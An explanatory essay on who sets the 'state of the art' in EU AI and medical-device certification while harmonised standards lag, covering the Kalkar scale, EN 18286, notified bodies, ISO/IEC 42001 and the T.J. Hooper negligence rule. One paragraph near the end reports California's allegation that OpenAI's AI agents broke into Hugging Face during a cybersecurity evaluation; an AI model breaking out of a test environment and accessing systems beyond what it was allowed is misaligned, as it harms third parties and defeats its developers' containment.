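# Who sets the state of the art in AI certification when formal standards lag

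## What does "state of the art" mean in law and certification?

In law and certification, the state of the art is the level of technical practice that a law or contract requires at a given time. Legislators use the phrase when a technology changes faster than they can amend a statute, because a rule that names one test or material would go out of date. Somebody then has to decide what the phrase currently requires. Usually a standards committee does this, but committees are slow, and a law often takes effect before they finish. This leaves a standards gap, a period in which a legal requirement exists or is about to apply but no formal standard specifies how to meet it. Until the standard arrives, the people who examine products have to decide. They include certification companies, auditors, test laboratories and the specialists who evaluate AI models, all referred to here as assessors.

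Assessors in different fields use the phrase "state of the art" differently. For a medical device, it means roughly what competent people already accept as good practice. Under the EU's code of practice for the most capable AI models, it means something more advanced than good practice. German lawyers use it for the middle level of a three-level scale.

### How EU product law works

Since 1985 the EU has followed a policy called the "New Approach". According to the European Ombudsman, this policy limits product legislation to "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. An essential requirement describes a result. For instance, the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices sets requirements for health, safety and performance, which manufacturers are to meet while taking account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

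A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the European Commission's request to support a law, and whose reference the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal. *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), describes the process for medical devices. The MDCG is made up of representatives from all EU countries and chaired by the Commission. First, the Commission issues a formal request. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, then draft the standard in technical committees. CENELEC mostly handles electrical equipment, and CEN handles most other devices. Consultants who work for the Commission, and who must stay independent of the committees, check the draft at three stages. The Commission then publishes the reference, publishes it with restrictions or refuses to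 publish it. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements and shows which requirements it does not cover.

A product that meets the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law takes it to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission says that for AI this will shift the burden of proof, so that a public authority that doubts a product has to disprove its conformity. The presumption applies only to what the annex covers. If a standard covers only part of a requirement, the maker has to find its own evidence for the rest.

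Harmonised standards also have a legal standing that other technical documents lack. In the James Elliott case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard with a published reference forms part of EU law, even though private organisations write it. In March 2024 the same court annulled a Commission decision refusing public access to standards on toy safety. By contrast, a checklist that circulates among auditors needs no Commission request or review, and its authors can keep it private. Following it also gives a maker no presumption of conformity. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, states in its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that even an official standards document cannot support that presumption if it contains only guidance and recommendations.

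Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. For many products, the maker does this alone. Riskier products must involve a notified body, which is an organisation, often a private company, that an EU country has designated to assess products before sale. The maker pays the notified body and often chooses it. Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a provider that needs a notified body may choose any of them, except when police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system.

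### Who appoints the assessors

Each EU country names a notifying authority. Under the model provisions in EU Decision 768/2008, on which later product laws build, this authority sets up the procedures for assessing would-be notified bodies and monitors them once they are operating. The country then notifies the Commission and the other member states of the bodies it has authorised. The Commission lists these bodies in a public database called NANDO, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Notification*, a glossary entry drawn from the Commission's guide to product rules.

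A country may leave the assessing and monitoring to its national accreditation body, which attests whether laboratories and certifiers are competent, and most countries now do. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2022)679* (2022) reports 2,507 notifications in 2022, of which 2,087 (83.2%) were based on accreditation, up from under half in 2009. For medical devices, MDCG's *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022) describes a separate process in which the national designating authority and a joint assessment team examine each applicant and later re-examine it.

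The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, also applies the presumption of conformity to assessors. Under Article 32, a body that meets the relevant harmonised standards for certifiers is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies. These rules address whether an assessor is fit to judge products, but they don't settle how demanding its assessments should be, so an accredited body with excellent procedures can still be unsure which test a new kind of product should have to pass.

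### What a maker does without a standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary, with small exceptions such as the medical device rules that make them binding for symbols and identification colours. A maker may instead use a European standard not cited in the Official Journal, a national or international standard, or its own technical solution, provided it can demonstrate that the solution meets the law. MDCG mentions a deeper risk assessment and a gap analysis as ways to do so. Outside these exceptions, neither a national authority nor a notified body may require a particular standard, even one described as "state of the art". A 2023 judgment that MDCG refers to as the Orona case supports this principle. The court reasoned that if only the measures in a harmonised standard counted as compliance, the law would exclude alternatives however safe they were, and would delay innovation.

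Without a standard, the maker loses the presumption of conformity and has to argue directly from the essential requirements that its product complies. On paper this is an inconvenience, but whoever assesses the argument needs some idea of what is good enough. The medical device regulations give some direction by requiring notified bodies to consider harmonised standards, official guidance and documents on best practice, whether or not the maker says it has followed them.

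This leaves room for an informal benchmark, which is a document, test or habit that assessors treat as the required level although no formal standard or law prescribes it. MDCG insists that "taking into consideration" a document differs from making it mandatory. That is surely right as a statement of law, but the difference may be small in practice. A maker that departs from the document its notified body uses must explain why, at its own expense, to the organisation whose certificate it needs. In *Standards and the state of the art*, BSI, the British standards organisation, whose group includes a notified body, repeats that no particular standard is mandatory. It then suggests that makers discuss with their notified body how it will review their documentation on the state of the art, and that they consider the latest version of a relevant standard even before the Official Journal cites it.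 A sensible maker would follow that advice and so learn the benchmark from the assessor.

Where harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, the Commission can instead adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements it issues itself. MDCG reported in 2024 that the Commission had never used this power outside medical devices, although several laws grant it. *Article 41* of the EU AI Act also grants it.

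Gaps of this kind are common enough to count as a normal phase in the life of a product law. The medical device regulation entered into force in 2017 and began to apply on 26 May 2021. The Commission adopted its request for the supporting standards on 14 April 2021, six weeks earlier, and in 2024 it extended the deadlines for some of them. For high-risk AI systems, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the legal duties themselves, after the Commission had named missing standards among the obstacles.

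### The German scale

Much of the clearest thinking about these phrases comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972, German authorities granted a first partial construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and a man who owned a farm within a mile of the site sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court doubted that parliament could use such a vague standard for such a serious matter and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act on 8 August 1978.

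In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court described three formulas that a legislature can use and the drawbacks of each.

- **Generally accepted rules of technology** (*allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik*). An authority or a court only has to find out what the majority of practising technicians think. That is fairly easy to establish, but the rule trails behind the technology.
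- **State of the art** (*Stand der Technik*). A method can count without general recognition and without confirmation in practice. The law keeps closer to the technology, and the authority has a harder time establishing and assessing the facts.
- **State of science and technology** (*Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik*). This formula, the one in the Atomic Energy Act, goes a step further and ties the duty to current scientific knowledge. The court derived from it a principle of the best possible protection against dangers and risks.

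The farm owner's side had a serious objection, that vague terms move decisions from an elected parliament to officials. The court conceded this, writing that agencies and courts have to make up the "regulatory deficit" that the legislature leaves. It accepted this because it thought fixed safety rules would be worse. Even if someone could write such rules, they would freeze protection at its level on the day parliament passed them, which the court called "regression at the expense of safety". The court also thought the executive was better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures.

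The Kalkar argument assumes that a public authority will fill the deficit. The judges had licensing agencies and courts in mind, with civil servants who answer to ministers and rulings that citizens can challenge. A private certifier does similar work where standards are missing, but without those checks, so the argument does not automatically apply to notified bodies.

German legislation also uses more than three such phrases. According to an article from the DVGW, the German gas and water association, the literature counts about forty variants of such clauses in German law. The article says the Kalkar decision first set them out as a theory of three levels.

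### Good practice or the forefront

International standards bodies define the term differently. Electropedia's *state of the art* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, reproduces a general definition from ISO/IEC Guide 2 of 2004. It defines the state of the art as a "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. The word "consolidated" excludes newly published results, but the definition gives little indication of how many people must have accepted a practice.

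Medical device practice has made the term more specific. ISO/IEC Guide 63 of 2019 keeps the older definition and adds a note tying the state of the art to what is currently "generally accepted" as good practice in technology and medicine. Under the note, a state-of-the-art solution need not be the most technologically advanced one. ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for devices, uses this wording, and regulators' guidance is very similar. MDCG nevertheless states that the state of the art "is not a legally defined concept" and lists half a dozen non-binding sources that describe it. One is a guide to clinical evaluation that counts benchmark devices and alternative treatments as part of the state of the art. Another is a 2019 Commission statement that the newest edition of a standard should count as state of the art whether or not the Official Journal cites it.

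On the Kalkar scale, the medical device meaning of "state of the art" sits close to the bottom step. The German court required general acceptance for the rules of technology but not for the state of the art. The EU phrase "generally acknowledged state of the art" combines the adjective from one German level with the noun from another, so a German engineer and a device consultant could use it to mean different things.

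The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and extra duties on providers of the most capable ones. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Commission judged the code adequate for showing compliance, but following it brings no presumption of conformity, which is reserved for harmonised standards.

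The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, defines three levels of methods. Best practice consists of the methods that providers of the most capable models accept as the best for assessing and reducing risk at a given time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The third level consists of methods more innovative than the state of the art. Signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The code also applies the term to particular duties, including model testing.

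"State of the art" therefore now has two levels under the AI Act. For high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric products, the European Commission's request for standards repeats the medical device phrase, "generally acknowledged state of the art". For the most capable general-purpose models, the code uses the term to mean the forefront of the field. A company that builds a high-risk product on its own frontier model could face both levels in one project.

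### One testing method under each definition

Suppose a laboratory develops a test that finds dangerous failures older tests miss, and has decent evidence that the test works. At first only that laboratory uses it, some years later half the industry does, and eventually everyone does. The table shows whether a maker would have to use the test, or something equally good, at each stage. The answers come from applying the definitions, and a court might disagree with several of them.

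| Definition | One leading laboratory uses it | Half the industry uses it | Everyone uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology (Kalkar) | No | Unclear: it depends on what most practitioners think | Yes |
| State of the art (Kalkar) | Possibly, if the authority can establish that it works | Very likely | Yes |
| State of science and technology (Kalkar) | Yes, if current science shows that safety needs it | Yes | Yes, plus anything better that science supports |
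| ISO/IEC Guide 2 | Probably not: the findings are not yet consolidated | Probably | Yes |
| ISO/IEC Guide 63 (medical devices) | No | Arguable | Yes |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Usually, unless a simpler method conclusively rules out the risk | Yes, and perhaps more | Yes, but it may no longer be enough |

"Yes" is a little too strong in the medical device row. The maker has to take the state of the art into account but may still show that another method works.

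In the first column, the same test, with the same evidence behind it, is optional for a pacemaker and close to compulsory for a frontier AI model. An assessor who moved from devices to AI and kept the old understanding of "state of the art" would require too little without noticing. In the last column, a method that every provider accepts no longer counts as state of the art under the code, because it has become best practice and the code defines the state of the art as beyond best practice. This keeps pressure on providers to improve, but when nobody has anything better than best practice, no method meets the definition.

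The assessor has most of the power in the middle column. Half an industry is neither a consensus nor a fringe, and the definitions based on acceptance don't specify how many practitioners must accept a practice before it counts as general. Use and acceptance can also differ. Firms may all run a cheap test that their own engineers think is poor, or agree that an expensive one is better but put off buying the equipment, so someone has to find out both what practitioners do and what they think of it. A notified body sees the technical files of many clients, while a single maker sees only its own laboratory and whatever its competitors publish. If the notified body concludes that a test has become normal, few makers are in a position to contradict it.

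## What can an AI assessor rely on when official standards are missing?

In December 2026, assessors of high-risk AI systems in the EU have only one finished harmonised standard to work from, which covers a company's quality management. The standards on risk management, logging, cybersecurity, accuracy and training data are still drafts. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they are meant for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, hiring and law enforcement. It also includes AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party check, such as many medical devices.

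### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. A timeline published by the Council of the EU gives April 2025 as the deadline. The standards bodies' committee missed it, and in 2025 the Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start. The timeline projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even on that schedule, providers (the Act's term for companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name) would have had almost no time to use the standards before the duties began.

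In October 2025 the standards organisations tried to speed up publication. Normally a draft goes out for public comment, called the enquiry, and the committee revises it before national members hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" shortcut. If the enquiry goes well, the draft skips the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. Assessors therefore can't assume that the committee has fixed the faults readers found in a standard published this way. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. But there was considerable pressure to deliver. A trade union account of the committee's November meeting in Copenhagen, CEN-CENELEC's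 *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, describes the Commission urging delivery of the "long-overdue standards".

European Union legislators then postponed the main high-risk duties. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties would have applied. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the recitals, legislators cite the late standards and the slow set-up of national supervision and conformity assessment as reasons for the delay.

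The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches a system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may therefore never have to meet the high-risk requirements for it, unless the system is intended for a public authority.

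### The one finished standard

On 12 July 2026, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management systems for AI providers. Their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal.

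Its legal coverage is a good deal narrower than that. The legal annex of the draft that went out for enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), covers three provisions (the prefix "prEN" marks a draft, and the final text may differ in detail):

- **Article 17**, the duty to run a quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reporting. It leaves out Article 17(2), which scales the duty to the size of the company.
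- **Article 72**, the duty to monitor a system after sale.
- **The first sentence of Article 11(1)**, the duty to draw up technical documentation before sale.

Risk management is covered only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. A separate standard is supposed to explain how to build one.

EN 18286 mostly covers duties on the company. The requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 8 to 15, and the standard supports a presumption of conformity for only one sentence of them. A provider could follow it and still have no agreed measure of whether its system is accurate enough or its training data good enough. An assessor can use EN 18286 to check that the provider has a testing procedure, but not to decide which test results are acceptable.

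### Where the drafts stand

iTeh Standards' listings for *AI Risk Management*, *AI trustworthiness framework* and *prEN 18282* give the stage of each draft. For the remaining topics, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 shows which documents were in preparation in October 2025.

| Topic | Article of the AI Act | Document | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Adopted July 2026, applicable as a harmonised standard October 2026 |
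| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026; publication planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Enquiry since 7 May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry since 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | In preparation in October 2025 |
| Data quality and bias | 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | In preparation in October 2025 |

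National bodies run their own comment periods. The German enquiry on prEN 18228 closed on 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards organisation. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 35 documents still in development at the AI committee.

The logging draft seems to have narrowed. In October 2025 the committee planned for it to cover transparency and human oversight as well (Articles 13 and 14), but the title and scope of the May 2026 version mention only logging. Transparency and human oversight will presumably get their own document, which would be further behind.

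EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal. At that pace, and if the planned dates hold, the Commission would cite the risk management standard around the middle of 2027 and the logging standard at the end of August, three months before the first duties apply. I wouldn't count on the planned dates, because both drafts were already about fifteen months late in May 2026, when they reached a step that the listings show as due in February 2025.

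Even a risk management standard published on time would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". To decide whether a system is fit to sell, it refers them to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the same phrase as in the Act, so a provider who looks to the standard for the required level is sent back to the law's wording. This is reasonable, since no single number could suit both an exam-marking tool and a border-control system. But somebody will still have to judge the level case by case after the standards gap has formally closed.

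### What the Act offers in the meantime

An assessor can start with Article 8, which requires high-risk systems to meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art in AI. The article does not specify whose acknowledgement counts, and the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider what information and technical access it will give, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". The amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine.

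Since 2 December 2026 the EU AI Act has banned the sale of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers systems for which such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, unless they have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures". According to the recitals, measures are adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the output. The recitals give examples, including data cleaning, refusal training and output filters, but don't specify how well any of them has to work. No harmonised standard will set that level, because the European Commission's request ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to Articles 9 to 15, and the ban is in Article 5. A provider of an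 image generator therefore has to work out the level currently required largely from what other providers do.

The Commission could close part of the gap itself by adopting common specifications, but Article 41 of the EU AI Act sets two conditions. First, the standards organisations must have refused the Commission's request for a harmonised standard, missed its deadline, or delivered one that departs from the request or deals poorly with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, with none expected "within a reasonable period".

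The missed deadlines make it easy to argue that the first condition is met for most topics. The second is harder to argue because drafts are out for enquiry and publication is planned for 2027, so the Commission can reasonably say that standards are on their way. It can repeat that argument whenever a new date is planned. Common specifications would also be more binding than standards, since a provider who departs from them must justify that its own solution is "at least equivalent". The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

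### A biometric system without a standard

Article 43 determines who checks a high-risk system before it is sold. For biometric systems, this depends on whether standards exist. Suppose a company sells software that compares faces in a stadium crowd with a list of banned visitors and wants to launch a new version in January 2028.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a biometrics company that has applied harmonised standards covering the requirements can either assess its system itself, a procedure called internal control, or go to a notified body. It must use a notified body if there are neither harmonised standards nor common specifications, or if it applies a standard only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, a notified body must assess the restricted part. Harmonised standards are voluntary in principle, but a company that prefers its own methods needs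 an outside assessment.

EN 18286 probably doesn't solve the company's problem, even though it is a harmonised standard and the company may have applied every clause. The opening words of Article 43 refer to standards used to show compliance with the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 covers almost none of those. The wording leaves some doubt, because the paragraph on regulated products requires standards "covering all requirements" in those articles and the one on biometrics doesn't. Still, the stricter reading seems right to me. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for the German accreditation body, also conclude in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the provider must use a notified body when standards are unavailable or not fully applied.

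The notified body then audits the company's quality management system and examines its technical documentation. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can access the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the company's tests are unsatisfactory. For logging, it could borrow the draft standard's special rules for remote biometric identification, which cover records of each period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the matches.

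Accuracy is more difficult to assess because Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and no cited standard gives a figure. The software might, for example, wrongly flag one visitor in 10,000 overall but one in 2,000 among older women. The notified body would probably look at files from its other clients, public test results such as those from the US standards agency NIST, and the latest draft of the accuracy standard. If it accepts one in 2,000, the company learns that this error rate is acceptable, and so do any consultants who work for its competitors.

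When the standard is missing, the company must use a notified body it could otherwise have avoided, and that body has more discretion because there is no standard to limit it. One argument for the rule is that an outside check makes most sense when there are no agreed criteria, since the company would otherwise assess its own work against criteria it had also written.

For the other uses in Annex III, such as education, hiring and law enforcement, the law requires providers to use internal control, whether or not standards exist. A company selling software that ranks job applicants decides for itself what the state of the art requires, perhaps with a consultant's help, and can put the software on sale without an outsider's approval. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to these uses, but it must consider whether notified bodies have the capacity.

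AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure for the product. Under the amended Article 43, the assessment must also cover the AI requirements and the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies already authorised under the product laws can do this work if their earlier assessment covered certain independence and competence requirements, and they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards. The manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements, so a missing AI standard can block self-assessment here too. The amended paragraph also provides that classifying a product as high-risk AI "does not affect the choice" of procedure. This is hard to reconcile with the condition on self-assessment,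 and manufacturers will need guidance.

Jacobs and colleagues doubt that procedures designed for other products suit AI at all. They argue that using these procedures produces a risk classification that neglects risks specific to AI. Their employer accredits certification bodies, so it has a stake in how assessment is organised. They finished the article before the 2026 amendments, but the problem they describe remains because the amended Act still relies on the product procedures.

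The amendments also made the Commission's AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment required for some systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that are integrated into a very large online platform. The Commission must give the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. It can remove the body if the work is inadequate, but the provider still pays the body directly. This arrangement lets the Commission see first-hand how notified bodies interpret the requirements in practice.

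### What fills the gap

Companies can't wait until 2027 to design products for 2028, and their customers want some assurance now. Several kinds of document have met that demand.

Some guidance comes from public or semi-public bodies. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a guide to conformity assessment under the Act. A 2024 technical report from European standards organisations, described in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, maps assessment procedures for AI and identifies gaps in existing certification schemes. In medical devices, notified bodies have written their own questionnaire on AI. These can help an assessor structure the work, but none gives a presumption of conformity.

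Companies also work from the drafts. DIN sells the German edition of the risk management draft from €173.40, although the cover carries a warning that the draft "is not a European Standard" and may change without notice. The iTeh page for the same draft has sponsored listings inviting readers to connect with "accredited certification bodies for this standard". The website probably generates these automatically, but a hurried buyer could easily conclude that certification to an unfinished text is already possible.

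The most prominent substitute is a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025. To get a certificate, an organisation chooses which of its activities it will cover. The organisation then sets a policy and objectives for AI, assesses risks and the effects of its systems on people, and selects controls from an annex, explaining any it leaves out. A certification company audits this work, usually returns every year, and renews the certificate after three years.

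The certificate is useful evidence because an outside auditor has checked that the company has documented responsibilities and that staff follow its procedures. A certified company has also done part of the work for EN 18286, because the standard it was certified against also covers leadership, planning, staff competence, documents and internal review. However, the certificate doesn't prove that an AI system meets the AI Act.

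A management system certificate covers a company's procedures rather than the quality of its products. Two companies with equally good procedures can make products of very different quality, and a company that sets its own risk criteria can follow them faithfully even when they are too low. A certificate for one cloud service also does not cover a hiring tool from the same company, so a buyer has to read the scope statement to see what was certified.

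The standards also differ in content. A table in the draft of EN 18286 compares its clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, and two entries have no counterpart. One is the strategy for regulatory compliance, in which the provider works out which legal requirements apply and how it will show that it meets them. The other is the chapter on operation and control, which covers deployment, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These are the parts that tie a management system to the duties in the Act. The table compares only main clauses, however, and the annexes of ISO/IEC 42001 do touch on suppliers and incidents.

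A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 has no special legal effect under the Act. A notified body may take it into account, and could reasonably spend less time checking staff training, for example. But it would be a mistake to accept the certificate in place of evidence about the product. The body may be tempted to do so because a certificate is easier to check than accuracy across demographic groups.

### Common practice in court

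If most companies hold the same certificate and run the same tests, does that make their practice good enough in law? The best-known answer comes from a shipping case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. The owner could point out that most coastal lines didn't supply their tugs with radios.

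In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the federal appeals court in New York held the tugs liable for not carrying radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that the courts ultimately decide what care is due. It mattered that an adequate radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. The trial judge had found that carrying one was already close to universal among tugs, counting sets that crew members owned. The court might therefore have reached the same result on custom alone, but lawyers remember the case for Hand's broader rule.

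Under this rule, an informal benchmark counts as evidence of proper care, often strong evidence, but a company can meet it and still lose in court. The required level of care comes close to the German "state of the art", which can include a method before most practitioners have accepted it. Knowing what went wrong gives a court an advantage over a notified body, but it is also a danger, because a precaution tends to look more obvious after the accident it would have prevented.

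The rule is part of American negligence law and does not determine what the EU's AI Act requires, but it may matter in California. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

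A court may therefore have to decide what adequate safeguards for such a test would have been. The European standards wouldn't settle this, since they concern products for the EU market and the incident happened during a developer's own testing. OpenAI could try to show that it isolated its agents as carefully as other leading developers do. Under California's model jury instructions, jurors may consider custom, but it doesn't necessarily decide the matter, which is close to Hand's view. The state would then want to show that better containment was available and affordable, as the radio was in 1928. For now the claims are only allegations, and the case could settle before a court reaches this question or be decided under a statute that makes industry practice irrelevant.

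## How did notified bodies come to define good practice for medical devices?

Medical device makers need to know what care is expected of them before something goes wrong and a court has to decide. Since the 1990s, they have found much of the answer in documents that no law requires them to follow. Notified bodies wrote some of these documents and helped write others.

### Who writes the guidance

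The EU first regulated medical devices through three directives dating from 1990 to 1998. Their requirements were short and general, so notified bodies in different countries had to agree on what to ask manufacturers for. Their coordination group, NB-MED, issued recommendations on practical matters such as which design changes a manufacturer has to report. The Commission published a second series, the MEDDEV papers, which its officials worked out with national authorities, industry and notified bodies. MEDDEV 2.7/1 is a guide to clinical evaluation, in which a manufacturer collects and weighs the evidence that its device is safe and works in patients. Its fourth revision came out in June 2016.

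Undercover tests of notified bodies and a scandal over breast implants added to the pressure for stricter law. In 2017 the EU replaced the directives with two regulations, one for medical devices and one for tests on samples such as blood. The MDCG, a group of national authorities chaired by the Commission, now issues the official guidance.

Notified bodies still publish their own papers, mostly through associations. Team-NB, their European association, states its main aims in the position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025): high standards of conformity assessment, uniform application of the regulations, and dialogue with regulators and industry. The position papers listed by Team-NB (2024) cover topics such as significant changes to older diagnostic tests, sampling plans for device reviews, and a template for notified bodies' opinions. IG-NB, an alliance of Germany's notified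 bodies, publishes questionnaires.

### Why makers follow it

None of this guidance is binding, but MDCG's *Questions and answers* (2025), a document on the requirements for notified bodies, explains why they should still apply MDCG guidance. The guidance contains the authorities' agreed reading of the law, and the regulations require notified bodies to take it into consideration. The EU's Court of Justice also often refers to such documents in its rulings, so a notified body that ignores them risks liability.

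A position paper by notified bodies has no public authority, but it may matter more to a manufacturer than one that has it, because the people who wrote the paper, or their colleagues, will review the manufacturer's technical documentation.

The ban on consultancy gives published papers extra weight. A notified body may not advise a maker on how to meet the requirements, since it would later have to judge its own advice. Under MDCG's strict interpretation of the ban, the notified body may explain its procedures and discuss which standards and guidance apply before a maker submits an application, but it may not review clinical data or check the maker's files for gaps. A start-up that wants to know whether its software is accurate enough therefore has to apply before the notified body may discuss whether its clinical data are sufficient.

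The ban doesn't cover guidance that a notified body publishes for everyone, so a public paper is one of the few lawful ways for assessors to tell makers what they expect. MDCG wants conversations with makers to concern "what needs to be fulfilled" rather than "how to fulfill" it. A list of questions suits that rule because a question can specify the evidence a maker needs without suggesting how to produce it. This may be one reason notified bodies like questionnaires.

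### From a consultancy's guideline to an assessors' questionnaire

The history of the notified bodies' questionnaire on AI begins with the Johner Institute, a German consultancy that helps device makers through audits. In *Medical devices with artificial intelligence*, a page advertising its services, the institute pointed out that neither EU device law nor the harmonised standards set specific requirements for machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data. It wrote that makers and notified bodies were both uncertain and often couldn't plan an audit. It also announced that it was developing a guideline "together with a notified body".

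*Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (Johner and Molnar, 2019) appeared in November 2019. Christian Johner, from a consultancy, and Christoph Molnar, from LMU Munich, wrote it with Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad of TÜV SÜD, a large German certification company with a notified body; the lawyer Christian Dierks; and Stefan Bunk and Sven Piechottka of the AI company Merantix. They wanted to explain what notified bodies expect and "to compensate for the lack of a harmonized standard (in the interim)".

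Their guideline consists of statements that an auditor can mark as met or not met. One is that the maker has listed the alternatives to machine learning and assessed their benefits, safety and performance. Another is that the maker has excluded "label leakage", a fault in which the training data give away the answer. The guideline states that it is neither law nor a harmonised standard, but it claims to describe the "state-of-the-art" that makers have to meet, and makers are asked to justify any omission that isn't obvious. That is an ambitious claim for a document written by seven people from five organisations, none of which was a regulator.

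In January 2020 the text was among the papers for a Brasília meeting of a focus group on AI for health at the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. *Good practices for health applications of machine learning* (Oala, Johner and colleagues, 2022) later set out a much longer checklist for the group. Johner was one of the paper's four editors, and the contributors included Molnar, Piechottka and staff of the Danish Medicines Agency, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority and the device maker Philips. The paper is informative only and creates no obligations.

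The ITU paper clearly draws on the 2019 guideline. In *Regulatory Requirements for Medical Devices with Machine Learning*, an article on its website, the consultancy Johner Institute wrote that the ITU working group was building on its guideline and might replace it. The two documents also share an example of how to set a target, with the same figures. It says that if 95% of radiologists who use the software are to detect a cancer, the algorithm needs a sensitivity of 97%. The example is slightly odd, because the share of radiologists who find a cancer differs from the share of cancers they find, so two groups are very unlikely to have invented it independently.

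The link to the notified bodies' questionnaire is harder to establish. IG-NB released the questionnaire's first public version on 6 November 2020, about a year after the guideline. TÜV SÜD said in a press release that it had helped compile the questionnaire and that an English version was on the Johner Institute's website. After several revisions, IG-NB and Team-NB adopted a joint version on 14 November 2024. Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024) lists 33 authors, including Purde and Rad.

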